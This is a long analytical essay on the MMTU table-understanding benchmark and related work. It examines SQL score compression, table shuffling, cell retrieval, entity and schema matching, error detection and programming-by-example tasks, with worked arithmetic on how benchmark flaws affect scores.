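Reasoning does not help on every task. The largest Qwen model comes in two separately trained variants with nearly the same overall score (52.9% with reasoning and 52.4% without). The reasoning variant is 15 points better at table question answering, but 17 points worse at both data cleaning and column relationships. In the first version of MMTU, GPT-4o scored 46% at naming a column's type using a knowledge base's terms, while the reasoning models o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 37% and 38%. According to Xing and colleagues, the reasoning models tended to invent types that the knowledge base doesn't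 contain.

No overall score for a 2026 model appears to be public, so nobody can say how much of the remaining 30% current models have solved. Developers can submit results by emailing their model's answers to the MMTU team in a file, but by July 2026 the leaderboard showed no outside entries.

A later paper, *TABQAWORLD*, uses only MMTU's questions on table question answering, fact checking and cell lookup. Most of these questions are older than MMTU, so the benchmark's 2025 release does not rule out contamination for them. The paper gives that release date as its reason for using MMTU in some experiments, because the models under test had been trained earlier. The fact-checking questions come from TabFact, which is from 2019, and those on table question answering come from FinQA, TableBench and a set of questions on Wikipedia. Only the lookup questions were new in 2025, and even they use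 tables that had been public since 2023.

### Why the SQL scores are so close together

The nine best models all score between 68.1% and 71.7% on text-to-SQL, while their overall scores range from 57.7% to 69.6%. On SQL alone, GPT-5-Chat would rank fifth, within a point of GPT-5, despite large differences between the two on other tasks. SQL scores still separate strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest on the leaderboard, scores 37.6%.

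This looks like a good argument for testing many tasks, but faulty gold answers could also push SQL scores together. Suppose a share e of the gold answers is wrong. A model is right on a fraction a of the sound questions, and on the faulty ones it matches the wrong gold answer with a frequency b. Its score is then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × b

If b is the same for all models, errors shrink the differences between them by the factor 1 − e. If a quarter of the gold answers were wrong, the observed difference of 3.6 points would correspond to a real difference of 4.8. If half were wrong, the real difference would still be only 7.2 points. For a real difference of 12 points to shrink to 3.6, 70% of the gold answers would have to be wrong, and models could then score 71% only by matching most of those wrong answers. Errors of this kind can therefore explain at most a small part of the compression.

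Wrong gold answers could account for much more if weaker models match them more often. Suppose 30% of the gold answers are wrong. One model gets 92% of the sound questions right and matches 22% of the faulty answers, so it scores 71.0%. Another gets 80% of the sound questions right but matches 38% of the faulty answers, so it scores 67.4%. The 12-point difference on the sound questions shrinks to 3.6 points overall. This is plausible because, in the audit by Jin and Zhu, a model fine-tuned for SQL had earned points on the uncorrected questions by making the annotators' mistakes. The nine models on MMTU are general-purpose, but some of them may well have learned from BIRD's public questions and queries.

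The revision of MMTU is a rough test of whether bad gold answers had been hiding a difference between models. If they had, removing some of them should have widened the gap. On SQL, o4-mini stayed 11.0 points ahead of GPT-4o after the revision, although both scores rose by 10 points. This is evidence against that explanation, but it is not conclusive, because o4-mini would have left in place any faulty answers it agreed with.

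As with SQL, the nine models' scores are close together on table matching and table joins, within 6 points of one another in each. In matching, they all score between 86% and 92%, so there isn't much room left for differences. SQL scores, however, have stopped near 70%, well short of any natural limit. Results for single datasets in the first version of MMTU also point to a problem with the benchmark's answers. On WikiSQL, which has the simplest queries, GPT-4o scored 74.5%, o4-mini 73.4% and DeepSeek-R1 72.0%. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain why three such different models each fail about a quarter of these questions. On Archer, a harder set, their scores differed more, at 21%, 44% and 38%.

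So the narrow range probably comes from a mix of easy questions that all good models answer, faulty ones that most of them fail, and too few hard ones in between. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5-Chat on other tasks is still real, since it does not depend on the SQL answers. It is unclear whether a clean SQL test would have shown it too.

### Longer tables and shuffled tables

Xing and colleagues also examined how the size and order of a table affect the scores. To test size, they sorted the questions within each task into four equal groups by prompt length and averaged each group's scores over all tasks. All four models in the first version's test (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1) became less accurate as the prompts got longer.

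However, the length of a "long" prompt varies widely by task. The longest quarter of prompts range from 249 to 425 tokens in entity matching and from 15,600 to 127,000 in a task on arithmetic relationships between columns. Long tables may also be harder for reasons other than length. For example, a table with more columns has more possible relationships to check, and a question with three tables requires more steps than a question with one. The test shows that models do worse on the benchmark's longer questions, but not that length itself is the cause.

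The shuffling test comes closer to isolating a cause because it compares the same questions with and without shuffling. Xing and colleagues randomly reordered the rows, the columns, or both, but kept the three leftmost columns in place because these often hold the names that identify each row. A relational table means the same in any order, so the scores should not have changed, but they fell for all the models. They fell more with shuffled columns than with shuffled rows, and most when both were shuffled.

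Some of this loss may be legitimate, because row order can carry information, as it does in a list of yearly results. A formula such as `=SUM(D2:D5)` also no longer covers the right cells once the rows have moved. Another possible cause is that models saw the tables in their original order during training, since most of MMTU's tables come from the web.

Average accuracy can also hide unstable answers. *RoTA* (2026) describes a system that gives a language model the text of a table and a separate encoding of its structure. Shuffling the rows and columns of the text lowered its accuracy on StructQA, a set of table questions, from 65.37% to 57.27%, but only 55% of its answers stayed the same. Many of the changes must have been from one wrong answer to another or from wrong to right, which doesn't lower accuracy. An older system, TAMO, lost nearly 7 points and kept 50.6% of its answers. The encoding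 of the structure stayed the same in both systems, but the order of the text still affected the answers.

Shuffling only the rows hurt these two systems at least as much as shuffling only the columns, so column order does not always matter more. RoTA lost 5.2 points with shuffled rows and 5.1 with shuffled columns, and TAMO lost 5.1 and 3.7.

Random shuffling also can't show how badly the worst order might affect a model. *The Power of Order* (2026) counts about 1.6 billion ways to arrange a table of eight rows and eight columns, and 130 billion for nine of each. It treats finding the most misleading arrangement as a separate problem, too large to solve by trying every order. Someone who uploads a spreadsheet is more likely to have an average order than the worst one, but an attacker could search for an order that produces a wrong answer.

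In the first version's test, the reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were less sensitive to file format than the chat models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did somewhat better with JSON, mainly when they had to find a cell in a large table. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) adds confidence intervals, based on 2,000 answers for each combination of model and format, and finds that the differences between HTML and the other format were within the margin of error for most models. It attributes this to differences in processing that appear in a model's early layers and fade in the later ones.

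### Finding one cell in a large table

A common test of long prompts, known as needle in a haystack, is to hide a sentence in a long document and ask the model to find it. By 2025 the test had become too easy to be useful. GPT-4o found the sentence every time, at every depth and document length tested.

Xing and colleagues built the same test for tables. They took 100 real tables with at least 50 rows and 50 columns, placed a simple fact in one cell, and asked GPT-4o to retrieve it. They repeated this for every combination of row and column and recorded how often the answer matched the cell. A spreadsheet user would find the answer at a glance from the row and column labels, without any calculation or judgment.

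GPT-4o did poorly, especially in columns far to the right. Its accuracy was 81% at row 50 and column 5, but only 43% at row 5 and column 50. Beyond the 25th column, it soon fell below 50%. Each position was tested on only 100 tables, so a single figure could be off by up to ten points, but the difference between these two positions is far too large to be due to chance.

A cell in column 50 is harder to find than one in row 50, even though both require counting to 50. The cell in column 50 comes after 49 others on the same line, hundreds or thousands of tokens after the header that names its column. Xing and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the models' training on one-dimensional text, though the column-by-column experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that the format causes much of it.

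The benchmark itself contains two versions of this test, with about 1,000 questions each. In one, the model gets a cell's position and returns its value, and in the other it does the reverse. The prompts run from 11,000 to 72,000 tokens. GPT-4o averages 47.0% on the two versions, but the strongest reasoning models of 2025 mostly solve them. GPT-5 reaches 92.9%, and GPT-5-mini does equally well at about a sixth of the cost per question, measured over the whole benchmark.

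Models that answer directly did not solve the task, and GPT-5-Chat scored 59.1%. Smaller models did not solve it even with reasoning. Qwen3-32B scored 26.5% with intermediate steps and 14.0% without. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B answered none of the roughly 2,000 questions correctly. A score of exactly zero probably has a cause other than inability to do the task, such as a prompt too long for the model or a reply in the wrong format.

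Xing and colleagues argue that every real task on a large table must be at least as hard as this one, because a model has to find the relevant cells before it can use them. That is true of a model that reads the table as text, but not of one that writes a program. People also usually ask for a value by name, such as Ada's total, rather than by position, such as row 5, column 50, and a name is easier to search for.

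### Two analyses of the errors

Xing and colleagues read a sample of the models' errors and found that the most common cause was failure to understand the table, at 38%. They also classified errors automatically, which gave a different most common cause and figures that are hard to reconcile with one another. Index misalignment, which means picking the wrong row or column, accounts for 28.3% of errors, but the broader category that includes it accounts for only 25.6%. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the two percentages refer to different sets of errors.

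The disagreement is not surprising, because many errors fit more than one category. For example, when one model miscounted and so reshaped a table on the wrong column, Xing and colleagues classified the error as a failure to understand the table. A program that compares the model's code with the correct code would detect a wrong argument in a function call, and could just as well classify it as a coding error.

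## Matching records, matching columns and cleaning data: the tasks from data management

Suppose the invented shop takes over a smaller one and wants to know how many customers it now has in Leeds. One line of SQL can count them, but the count will be wrong if Ada is in both customer lists under different spellings, if some addresses lack a city, or if somebody has typed "Leedes". Companies often have this problem because they keep their data in many systems, built by different people at different times. Database researchers have worked for decades on combining and repairing tables, which has to happen before anyone can query them reliably.

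### Five tasks

Two rows are enough to illustrate each task.

| Task | First row | Second row | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity matching | Ada Byron, 12 Mill Lane | A. Byron, 12 Mill Ln | The rows describe the same customer |
| Schema matching | `cust_nm`: Ada Byron, `town`: Leeds | `full_name`: Ben Cole, `city`: York | `cust_nm` matches `full_name`, and `town` matches `city` |
| Filling in missing values | Leeds, United Kingdom | York, (empty) | United Kingdom |
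| Error detection | `city`: York | `city`: Leedes | "Leedes" is an error |
| Join discovery | Order 101, `customer`: 7 | Customer `id`: 7, Ada Byron | `customer` in the orders refers to `id` in the customer list |

*Can LLMs Clean Up Your Mess?* (2026), a survey, divides error processing into finding wrong values and then repairing them. MMTU tests only whether a model can find them. MMTU also has two kinds of join task. In one, a model gets a set of tables and has to find every pair of columns that link them through equal values. In the other, the values differ but belong together, such as a country and its capital.

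### GPT-3 and the first trials

Early matching systems used handwritten rules. Since the 2000s, most have learned from labeled pairs, and by the early 2020s the best were fine-tuned BERT-type models, which are smaller and older than today's large language models (Peeters and Bizer, *Using ChatGPT for Entity Matching*, 2023). Each task needed its own system and training data.

In *Can Foundation Models Wrangle Your Data?*, Narayan, Chami and colleagues (2022) instead tested a single general model, GPT-3, on five tasks: entity matching, schema matching, error detection, filling in missing values and transforming data. For entity matching, the prompt listed each product's column names and values and ended with "Are Product A and Product B the same?" For error detection, the question was whether a given cell contained an error. For a missing value, the prompt ended with the name of the empty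 column and a question mark.

They ran each task without examples and then with up to ten solved examples in the prompt, and they spent at most an hour per task choosing those examples. The scores here are F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, except for missing values, where they are accuracy.

| Task and dataset | Best earlier system | GPT-3 without examples | GPT-3 with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity matching, Beer | 94.4 | 78.6 | 100 |
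| Entity matching, Amazon-Google | 75.6 | 54.3 | 63.5 |
| Missing values, Restaurant | 77.2 | 70.9 | 88.4 |
| Error detection, Hospital | 94.4 | 6.9 | 97.8 |
| Error detection, Adult | 99.1 | 0.0 | 99.1 |
| Schema matching, Synthea | 38.5 | 0.5 | 45.2 |

When given examples, GPT-3 beat the fine-tuned system on three of the seven matching datasets and tied with it on a fourth. It did worst where the descriptions were full of jargon. In the Amazon-Google dataset, which lists software, it failed to match "pcanywhere 11.0 host only cd-rom xp 98 nt w2k me" with "symantec pcanywhere 11.0 windows".

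The jump in error detection is weak evidence that a model could find the mistakes in a real table. The errors in the Hospital data are artificial, and many consist of a letter replaced by "x", a pattern a model can pick up from a few examples.

The scores also depended heavily on the prompt. When Narayan and colleagues replaced "the same" with "equivalent", F1 changed by an average of 9.4 points across three datasets, falling from 98 to 85 on one and rising from 89 to 100 on another. F1 was 14.7 points lower with random examples than with hand-picked ones. These tests used at most 200 pairs per dataset, so part of the variation is probably noise. A year later, Peeters and Bizer found that written matching rules helped ChatGPT as much as solved examples did. Solved examples make every prompt longer, which raises the fee.

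Entity matching and missing values then became part of HELM, a standard test that Stanford researchers published in late 2022. It covered 30 language models and dozens of scenarios. Its shorter successor, HELM Lite, dropped both tasks. In 2023, Li and colleagues used 18 table tasks, including entity matching, schema matching, error detection and missing values, to train and test their Table-GPT models, which were versions of GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT.

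These tasks were less new to language models than Xing and colleagues suggest. Narayan and colleagues had already tested GPT-3 on MMTU's seven entity matching datasets, and another MMTU task, matching column headers to values, uses data from Table-GPT.

### Scores from 98% to 17%

These are the results of Xing and colleagues for GPT-5 and for its chat version, in percent:

| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Chat |
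|---|---|---|
| Entity matching | 98.2 | 95.5 |
| Joining related values, such as countries and capitals | 89.0 | 84.8 |
| Filling in missing values | 74.2 | 59.9 |
| Finding joins on equal values | 69.2 | 66.5 |
| Splitting unseparated lists into columns | 59.8 | 60.4 |
| Error detection | 17.0 | 11.9 |

GPT-5 scored about 94% on schema matching. Reasoning seems to help most with missing values and not at all with splitting lists. Judging by the table, models can recognize duplicate customers almost perfectly but can hardly find a typo, though both conclusions need checking.

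### What "never a match" would score

Most pairs of records in a matching dataset describe different things, so a program that always answers "no" is usually right. Mudgal, Li and colleagues (2018) compiled the standard versions of the seven datasets for *Deep Learning for Entity Matching*, and their counts show how often "no" is the correct answer.

| Dataset | Pairs | True matches | Accuracy of "never a match" (%) | GPT-5-Chat on MMTU (%) |
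|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart-Amazon | 10,242 | 962 | 90.6 | 94.8 |
| Amazon-Google | 11,460 | 1,167 | 89.8 | 87.2 |
| Fodors-Zagats | 946 | 110 | 88.4 | 100 |
| Beer | 450 | 68 | 84.9 | 96.6 |
| DBLP-ACM | 12,363 | 2,220 | 82.0 | 98.3 |
| DBLP-Scholar | 28,707 | 5,347 | 81.4 | 96.2 |
| iTunes-Amazon | 539 | 132 | 75.5 | 95.3 |
| **Average** | | | **84.7** | **95.5** |

MMTU's score is probably the share of correct answers, since the question is yes-or-no. If so, and if its sample has about the same proportion of matches, a program that answered "no match" every time would score about 85%. GPT-5-Chat would do worse than that program on Amazon-Google, presumably because it reports too many matches between different editions of the same software, which have almost the same name.

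The same assumptions give a rough idea of F1. About 15.3% of pairs are matches, and GPT-5 is wrong on 1.8% of pairs. Its F1 would be 0.94 whether all its errors were missed matches or all were false matches. For GPT-5-Chat, which is wrong on 4.5% of pairs, F1 would be between 0.83 and 0.87. The gap between the two models is therefore under 3 points in accuracy but 7 to 12 points in F1. GPT-5 is still very good at this task, but "near the ceiling" describes its overall accuracy better than its performance on matches, which are what a user is looking for.

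*EDGELM* (Omidvartehrani, Daviran and colleagues, 2026) reports both accuracy and F1, so its results need no such assumptions. On three of the seven datasets, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite without examples had an average accuracy of 95.1% and an F1 of 0.781. Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 66.8%, about 20 points below the accuracy of always answering "no match" on those datasets.

### How complete are the error labels?

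MMTU's error detection questions come from real columns that Chen, He and colleagues (2025) labeled for *Auto-Test*, a system that learns rules for spotting errors. One rule applies when a classifier identifies 85% of a column's values as countries, and it flags any value that scores almost zero, such as the misspelling "Liechstein". The labeled set has 2,400 columns from spreadsheets and relational tables. The model being tested gets one column at a time, without the rest of the row.

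Real errors in such columns are often easy to see, such as "febuary" among months, "Germany" among codes for American states, or "new facility" among dates. Others are hard to tell from unusual but correct values. "Farimont" in a list of cities is a misspelling, but "goodlettsville" and "antioch" are real places, and "omayra" is a real first name. An annotator who doesn't look up every odd value will miss some errors, and the benchmark will then mark a model wrong for reporting them.

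An example shows how much missing labels could lower a score. For a task whose answer is a set of values, the score is presumably F1, which is twice the number of correct reports divided by the number of reported values plus the number of labeled errors. Suppose the annotators labeled 100 errors and a model reports 600 values, including 60 of the 100. Its F1 is 120/700, or 0.17. If the annotators had overlooked another 100 errors and the model had found them all, its F1 with complete labels would be 320/800, or 0.40. So even if half of all the errors had no label, its score would still be low. Nobody appears to have audited these labels as Jin and Zhu audited BIRD's queries, so the real share of unlabeled errors is unknown. Using o4-mini to remove MMTU questions with suspect answers hardly changed the data cleaning scores, which is weak evidence that the labels are not the main problem.

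A better explanation is that errors are rare. If a column has 10,000 values and 20 of them are errors, a model that finds 15 of the errors and wrongly flags just 1% of the correct values raises about 100 false alarms, so its F1 is only 0.22. A model told to look for errors also tends to report oddities that a person would not think worth mentioning.

Examples improve error detection. Omidvartehrani and colleagues tested the task on three other datasets, where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had an F1 of 0.44 and an accuracy of 90.8% without examples. With five solved examples that resembled the cell in question, its F1 rose to 0.77. Their method, which chooses similar cases with the opposite answer and cases the model had previously got wrong, reached 0.83. The model evidently had much of the necessary ability but did not know what counted as an error in that table. MMTU's 17% is therefore a fair measure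 of what happens when a user asks a model to check an unfamiliar column, but probably underestimates what the model could do with a little guidance.

In a product, false alarms may matter more than missed errors. Chen and colleagues describe an Excel feature that shows suspected errors as suggestions for the user to accept or reject. Users will stop reading the suggestions if five out of six are wrong.

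### One pair at a time, or the whole list

MMTU presents each pair of records separately, whereas a person with two customer lists would look through the second list for the best match for each customer in the first. *Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (Su, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares these two approaches. Its benchmark, LROBench, has 350 questions that SQL alone can't answer, drawn from 27 databases. Each requires a language model to filter, match, fill in, group or sort data.

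For matching, they tried three methods. The model could judge every pair separately, take one row and pick its matches from the whole other list, or see both lists and return all the matches at once. With lists of n and m rows, this takes n × m calls, n calls or a single call. These are the F1 scores for matching rows, with the average cost for GPT-5:

| What the model sees in one call | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Max | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Cost with GPT-5 |
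|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.829 | 0.862 | 0.797 | $0.338 |
| One row and the other list | 0.934 | 0.922 | 0.941 | $0.085 |
| Both lists | 0.961 | 0.735 | 0.929 | $0.029 |

Existing systems usually judge pairs, but with GPT-5 this method performs worst and costs the most. Su and colleagues explain this with two lists of executives. A model given only "Jon Moeller" and "Jon R. Moeller" may reject the pair because of the middle initial. Given the whole list, it can match them because no other entry is close and both are listed as working at Procter & Gamble.

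They conclude that showing everything at once is generally best for matching, but their results for matching rows support this only for GPT-5. Qwen3-Max did far worse with both full lists than with single pairs, and Claude did slightly better with one row at a time. The middle method is the safest choice because it scored above 0.92 with all three models.

GPT-5 scores 0.829 for single pairs on LROBench, compared with 98% on MMTU, although some of the data come from the same public collection of matching datasets. The two benchmarks use different measures and different pairs. MMTU's datasets contain preselected pairs, of which roughly one in seven is a match. In LROBench the model compares every row with every other, so there are far more non-matches and many more chances for a false match.

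### Forty-one schema matching tasks

Matching columns looks nearly solved on MMTU, where the model is given two tables. In a company, the target is often a database with many tables, several of which may have a column called `currency`. In *No Fixed Configuration Is Best*, Kirlik, Zheng and Sriram (2026) tested current models on this harder version. They ran a pipeline, a fixed series of searches and model calls, on 41 tasks with 3,162 columns from areas such as medicine and accounting. The score is the share of columns for which the first answer was correct.

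The step that mattered most is an optional one that assigns each source table to one target table and looks for matches only in that table and the tables linked to it. This excludes similar columns elsewhere, but it also excludes the correct match if that lies outside those tables. The restriction raised accuracy by 30 points on a task that converts intensive care records to a common medical format, but lowered it by 52 points on a task in which each source table combined columns from many others. On average, the pipeline scored 75.7% with the restriction and 83.1% without it.

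Choosing the better setting for each task would give 87.8%, but always choosing correctly would require knowing the answers in advance. Choosing a setting for each column could raise the score further, because columns of the same table can need different settings. In one billing task, the pipeline found the customer's home currency only with the restriction and the invoice number only without it.

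Kirlik and colleagues therefore ran both versions with Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model, and asked the much stronger Claude Fable 5.2 to choose for the 26% of columns where the versions disagreed. Accuracy rose to 91.5%. Part of the gain came from having a better model look at the hard cases, since accuracy was already 89.5% when Fable 5.2 saw only the candidates from the unrestricted search. Adding the other candidates gained about 2 points, with a margin of error that just includes zero.

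By comparison, tuning every numeric setting, such as how many candidates to keep, gained at most 2.9 points on a smaller set of 35 tasks. A schema matching score therefore depends on the pipeline at least as much as on the model, and a pipeline that does well on one company's database may fail on another's.

### Blocking, scale and cost

Two lists of 10,000 customers each form 100 million pairs. A typical matching question in MMTU has about 230 tokens, so asking about every pair would take about 23 billion tokens. At the November 2026 prices from Kirlik and colleagues, the input alone would cost $2,300 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $184,000 with Claude Fable 5.2.

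Real systems avoid this through blocking, a quick first step that discards obvious non-matches. The shop might compare only customers with the same postcode. If that leaves 200,000 pairs, the input costs about $5 with the cheap model and $370 with the expensive one.

Blocking also reduces the number of false matches. Suppose each of the 10,000 customers in one list has exactly one match in the other, and the model finds all of these but wrongly accepts 1% of the non-matches. Over all 100 million pairs, it would report about a million false matches, and only 1% of its reported matches would be right. Over the 200,000 pairs that remain after blocking, it would report 1,900 false matches, and 84% of its reported matches would be right. This assumes that blocking loses no true pairs, but if Ada has moved and the lists have different postcodes for her, her pair never reaches the model. Public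 matching datasets consist of pairs that have already been through such a step, so scores on them don't account for matches lost earlier.

A more flexible form of blocking turns each row into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for rows with similar meanings, and compares each row only with those whose embeddings are closest. In *Towards Universal Tabular Embeddings*, Vogel, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) tested 13 ways of computing embeddings on 87 datasets, nine of them for finding similar rows. The best method depended on the task, so this step too needs testing on a company's own data.

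Putting everything into one prompt doesn't solve the problem. Su and colleagues gave GPT-5 growing lists of football players and asked which had been born after the fall of the Berlin Wall. Its output became malformed somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 rows, although the prompt was far below the model's limit. Processing the rows one by one gave perfect answers until the 30-minute time limit. Batches of fewer than 100 rows kept the quality high at much lower cost. Their main benchmark couldn't have revealed the failure on long lists because its input tables average 139 rows. They kept the tables small because experts had to check every result by hand.

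A model's answers to separate questions can also contradict each other. It may say that record A matches B and B matches C, but that A and C are different people. A test counts this as one mistake in three, but in a customer database somebody has to decide whether to merge all three records, and one false match can combine two customers' entire histories.

Tang, Su and colleagues (2026) worked on this larger problem in *Unlocking the Power of Large Language Models for Multi-Table Entity Matching*. They used small language models only to put the records into a uniform format, for example by converting all song lengths to seconds. They then used embeddings to find candidate matches and removed records that did not fit their group. A group counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right records. On music data from five sources, F1 was 92.8 with about 19,000 records, 86.2 with 194,000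 and 73.3 with 1.9 million. On five million records of people, it was 41.8. Five of the six earlier methods they ran for comparison had produced no result on the two largest datasets after seven days.

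## Inferring programs and formulas: the tasks from programming languages

After merging its two customer lists, the shop may still have "Ada Byron" in some rows and "Byron, A." in others. Most spreadsheet users can't write a program to convert thousands of names, but they can convert one by hand and let the computer work out the rule. Researchers in programming languages developed this approach, called programming by example. MMTU includes several tasks of this kind, plus two in which the model has to infer a program or a formula without examples.

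### A small language for editing text

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) studied Excel help forums and found that users mostly explained what they wanted by giving examples. One user needed a 12-character code from lines such as "John DOE 3 Data [TS]865-000-0000". An expert sent a program that took the 12 characters after the bracket, but some lines had no bracket. The expert's next program took the three characters before the first hyphen and the eight after it, but it failed on a line containing the name "GEDA-MARY". A third program, which looked for groups of three, three and four characters separated by hyphens, worked on the whole sheet, but exchanges like this could take days.

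Gulwani built a system that does the expert's job in less than a tenth of a second per round, on average. It searches a small language designed for editing text instead of a general one such as Python. A program in this language joins pieces of text. Each piece is either a fixed string, such as a comma, or a part of the input between two positions, such as "from the start to the last slash". Loops can repeat a step, and conditions can treat different formats differently. The search works roughly as follows:

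1. For the first example, the system finds all the programs in the language that turn the input into the output, apart from some with complicated loops.
2. It does the same for every further example and keeps only the programs that fit all of them. If no simple program does, it sorts the examples into as few groups as it can and looks for a condition that separates the groups.
3. It ranks the programs that are left, and the user runs the best one on the other rows.

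The first step can involve an enormous number of programs. An output of n characters can be cut into pieces in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, which is 256 for the nine characters of "Byron, A.", and there may be many ways to produce each piece. But the output has only n(n+1)/2 stretches of text, counted by where they start and end, which is 45 in this example. The system works out how to produce each stretch once, then stores whole programs as paths from one stretch to the next, so it never has to list the programs one by one.

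Microsoft brought the technique to Excel in 2013 as Flash Fill, which Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe as a first mass-market product of this research.

### Two programs that fit the same name

Suppose a user types "Byron, A." next to "Ada Byron". One program that fits takes the second word, adds a comma and a space, and finishes with the first letter of the name and a full stop. Another does the same with the last word instead of the second. The two agree on Ada but not on the rows below her:

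| Name | Program using the second word | Program using the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Byron | Byron, A. | Byron, A. |
| Cleo M. Hart | M, C. | Hart, C. |
| Ken McMillan, II | McMillan, K. | II, K. |

If the user corrects Cleo's row, the system can discard the program that uses the second word, but the remaining program gets Ken's name wrong. For a list that includes names like Ken's, Gulwani gives a conditional program that takes the word before the comma if the name has one, and the last word otherwise.

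More examples reduce this ambiguity but can't remove it. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) points out that any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs that differ on new data. Ranking these programs therefore means guessing what people usually want. A language model makes a similar guess when it writes the program it rates most plausible.

Some systems ask the user instead of guessing. Gulwani's system can point out rows that have more than one interpretation and ask for the right output. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) describes a method that asks the user a multiple-choice question about how the candidate programs differ. *Program Synthesis via Test-Time Transduction* (2025) uses the inputs of the remaining rows to choose a program, and notes that most earlier work assumed there were enough examples to determine a single program. A benchmark that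 wrongly makes this assumption will fail a model for choosing a different but equally reasonable program.

### GPT-5's scores on the MMTU tasks

The scores here are percentages from Xing and colleagues. The figure of about 25 is an estimate based on GPT-5's average for the whole table transformation category.

| Task | What the model gets | GPT-5 | GPT-5-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transforming a column by example | A column and a few of the desired outputs | 69.4 | 50.1 |
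| Turning one table into another (Scythe) | The input table and the output table | 95.0 | 66.7 |
| Turning one table into another (AutoPandas) | The input table and the output table | 88.9 | 59.3 |
| Reshaping a table into a relational one (Auto-Tables) | An irregular table | 71.0 | 50.0 |
| Reaching a target schema | A table and a sketch of the desired result | about 25 | 24.2 |
| Predicting a formula (Auto-Formula) | A sheet and the position of an empty cell | 17.0 | 8.1 |

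Gulwani's system was built for the task of transforming a column. Xing and colleagues' definition of this task mentions only that the program's output should match the user's examples. A program could do that by listing the answers to those examples, so a score of 69% suggests that the test also covers rows beyond them. A related task requires facts instead of text editing, for example to find a company's stock ticker from its name. GPT-5 scores 71% on that task.

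Scythe and AutoPandas are research systems from 2017 and 2019 that infer programs from an input table and an output table, Scythe in SQL and AutoPandas in Pandas. MMTU uses their test problems. With the shop's orders as input, the output might be this table:

| customer | total |
|---|---|
| Ada | 75 |
| Ben | 12 |
| Cleo | 20 |

A model should infer that the program groups the orders by customer and adds up the totals:

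```
orders.groupby("customer")["total"].sum()
```

Only Ada's row shows that the program has to add up each customer's orders. Ben and Cleo have one order each, so the sum, average and maximum are the same for each of them. Without Ada, a program that took each customer's largest order would pass, because Xing and colleagues require only that the program produce the given output from the given input. The 95% and 89% scores therefore measure how often GPT-5 finds a program that fits the example, without testing whether that program would still be right with next month's orders.

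The problems are also few and small. The printed scores are consistent with about 60 problems from Scythe and 27 from AutoPandas, so GPT-5 missed about three in each. Half the prompts are shorter than 300 tokens, and the longest has 728. Since the problems have been public for years, models may have seen some of them in training.

Even so, GPT-5 leads GPT-5-Chat by 28 points on Scythe, whose problems come from a system for writing SQL, although the two models are within a point of each other on text-to-SQL. Besides the wrong gold answers in text-to-SQL, a likely reason is that a reasoning model can work through a candidate program on a small table and check the result against the desired output before it answers, whereas text-to-SQL questions don't include a desired output.

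In the target schema task, the user knows what the finished table should look like but can't provide it. A manager might want a table with the columns `city`, `month` and `revenue` but need the program to get the numbers. The model gets only a sketch of that table, which doesn't specify details such as whether revenue includes cancelled orders. Low scores are therefore to be expected if the grader accepts only one result.

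### The right operation on the wrong column

Many spreadsheet tables are easy for people to read but hard to query. Harris and Gulwani took an example from an Excel forum for *Spreadsheet Table Transformations from Examples* (2011), in which each row lists the dates when a person obtained up to three qualifications. The shop might record its customers' monthly spending in the same layout:

| | January | February | March |
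|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| Ben | 12 | | 18 |
| Cleo | | 20 | 40 |

The forum user wanted a relational table with one row for each date. The shop's table would have one row for each amount, such as "Ada, January, 30". It would have seven rows, because two of the nine cells are empty. In Harris and Gulwani's version of the task, the system gets an example of the result. Auto-Tables, a 2023 project by some of the researchers who later built MMTU, requires the system to infer the transformation from the irregular table alone.

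Xing and colleagues give an example of a model that failed at this. The table lists baseball teams and their World Series appearances, with all the years of a team's appearances in one cell. Two of its rows are:

| Series appearances | Team | Wins | Losses | Win % | Season(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Toronto Blue Jays | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1992, 1993 |
| 4 | Kansas City Royals | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 1980, 1985, 2014, 2015 |

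A relational version of the table needs a separate row for each year, so Toronto should have two rows and Kansas City four. The Pandas operation for this is "explode". The model chose it and correctly named "Season(s)" as the column to split, but the answer had to give the column's position, counting from 0. The model counted "Season(s)" as the fifth column and answered 4, but it is the sixth, so the correct answer is 5. Position 4 is the winning percentage. Each cell in that column holds a single number, so exploding it splits nothing and leaves each team's years together in one cell.

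The mistake is partly a product of the answer format. In ordinary Pandas code, the model could have written the column's name, which it knew:

```
teams.explode("Season(s)")
```

The program would first have to split the text at the commas. Positions are useful here because irregular tables often lack reliable column names. But a model that can run code would usually notice the mistake when the table came back unchanged. It is unknown how many of GPT-5's failures on Auto-Tables are of this kind.

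### Guessing the formula in an empty cell

In the formula task, a model gets a spreadsheet and has to predict the formula that belongs in one of its cells, without a request from the user. The questions come from *Auto-Formula* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), which collected real spreadsheets from Cisco, Texas Instruments, Enron and the energy company PGE.

In one of their examples, a column holds values in cells C7 to C37, and the word "Brown" is in C41. The user is about to enter a formula next to it, in D41. The recorded formula counts how often "Brown" appears in the column:

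```
=COUNTIF(C7:C37,C41)
```

Chen and colleagues count a prediction as correct only if its functions and all its cell references match the recorded formula exactly. The following formula returns the same number, but it fails because it contains the word itself instead of a reference to C41:

```
=COUNTIF(C7:C37,"Brown")
```

MMTU probably also compares formulas as text. Its documentation mentions running code for SQL and data transformation, and Xing and colleagues describe scoring by execution only for SQL and Python. If so, some of the GPT-5 formulas marked wrong would have computed the right value.

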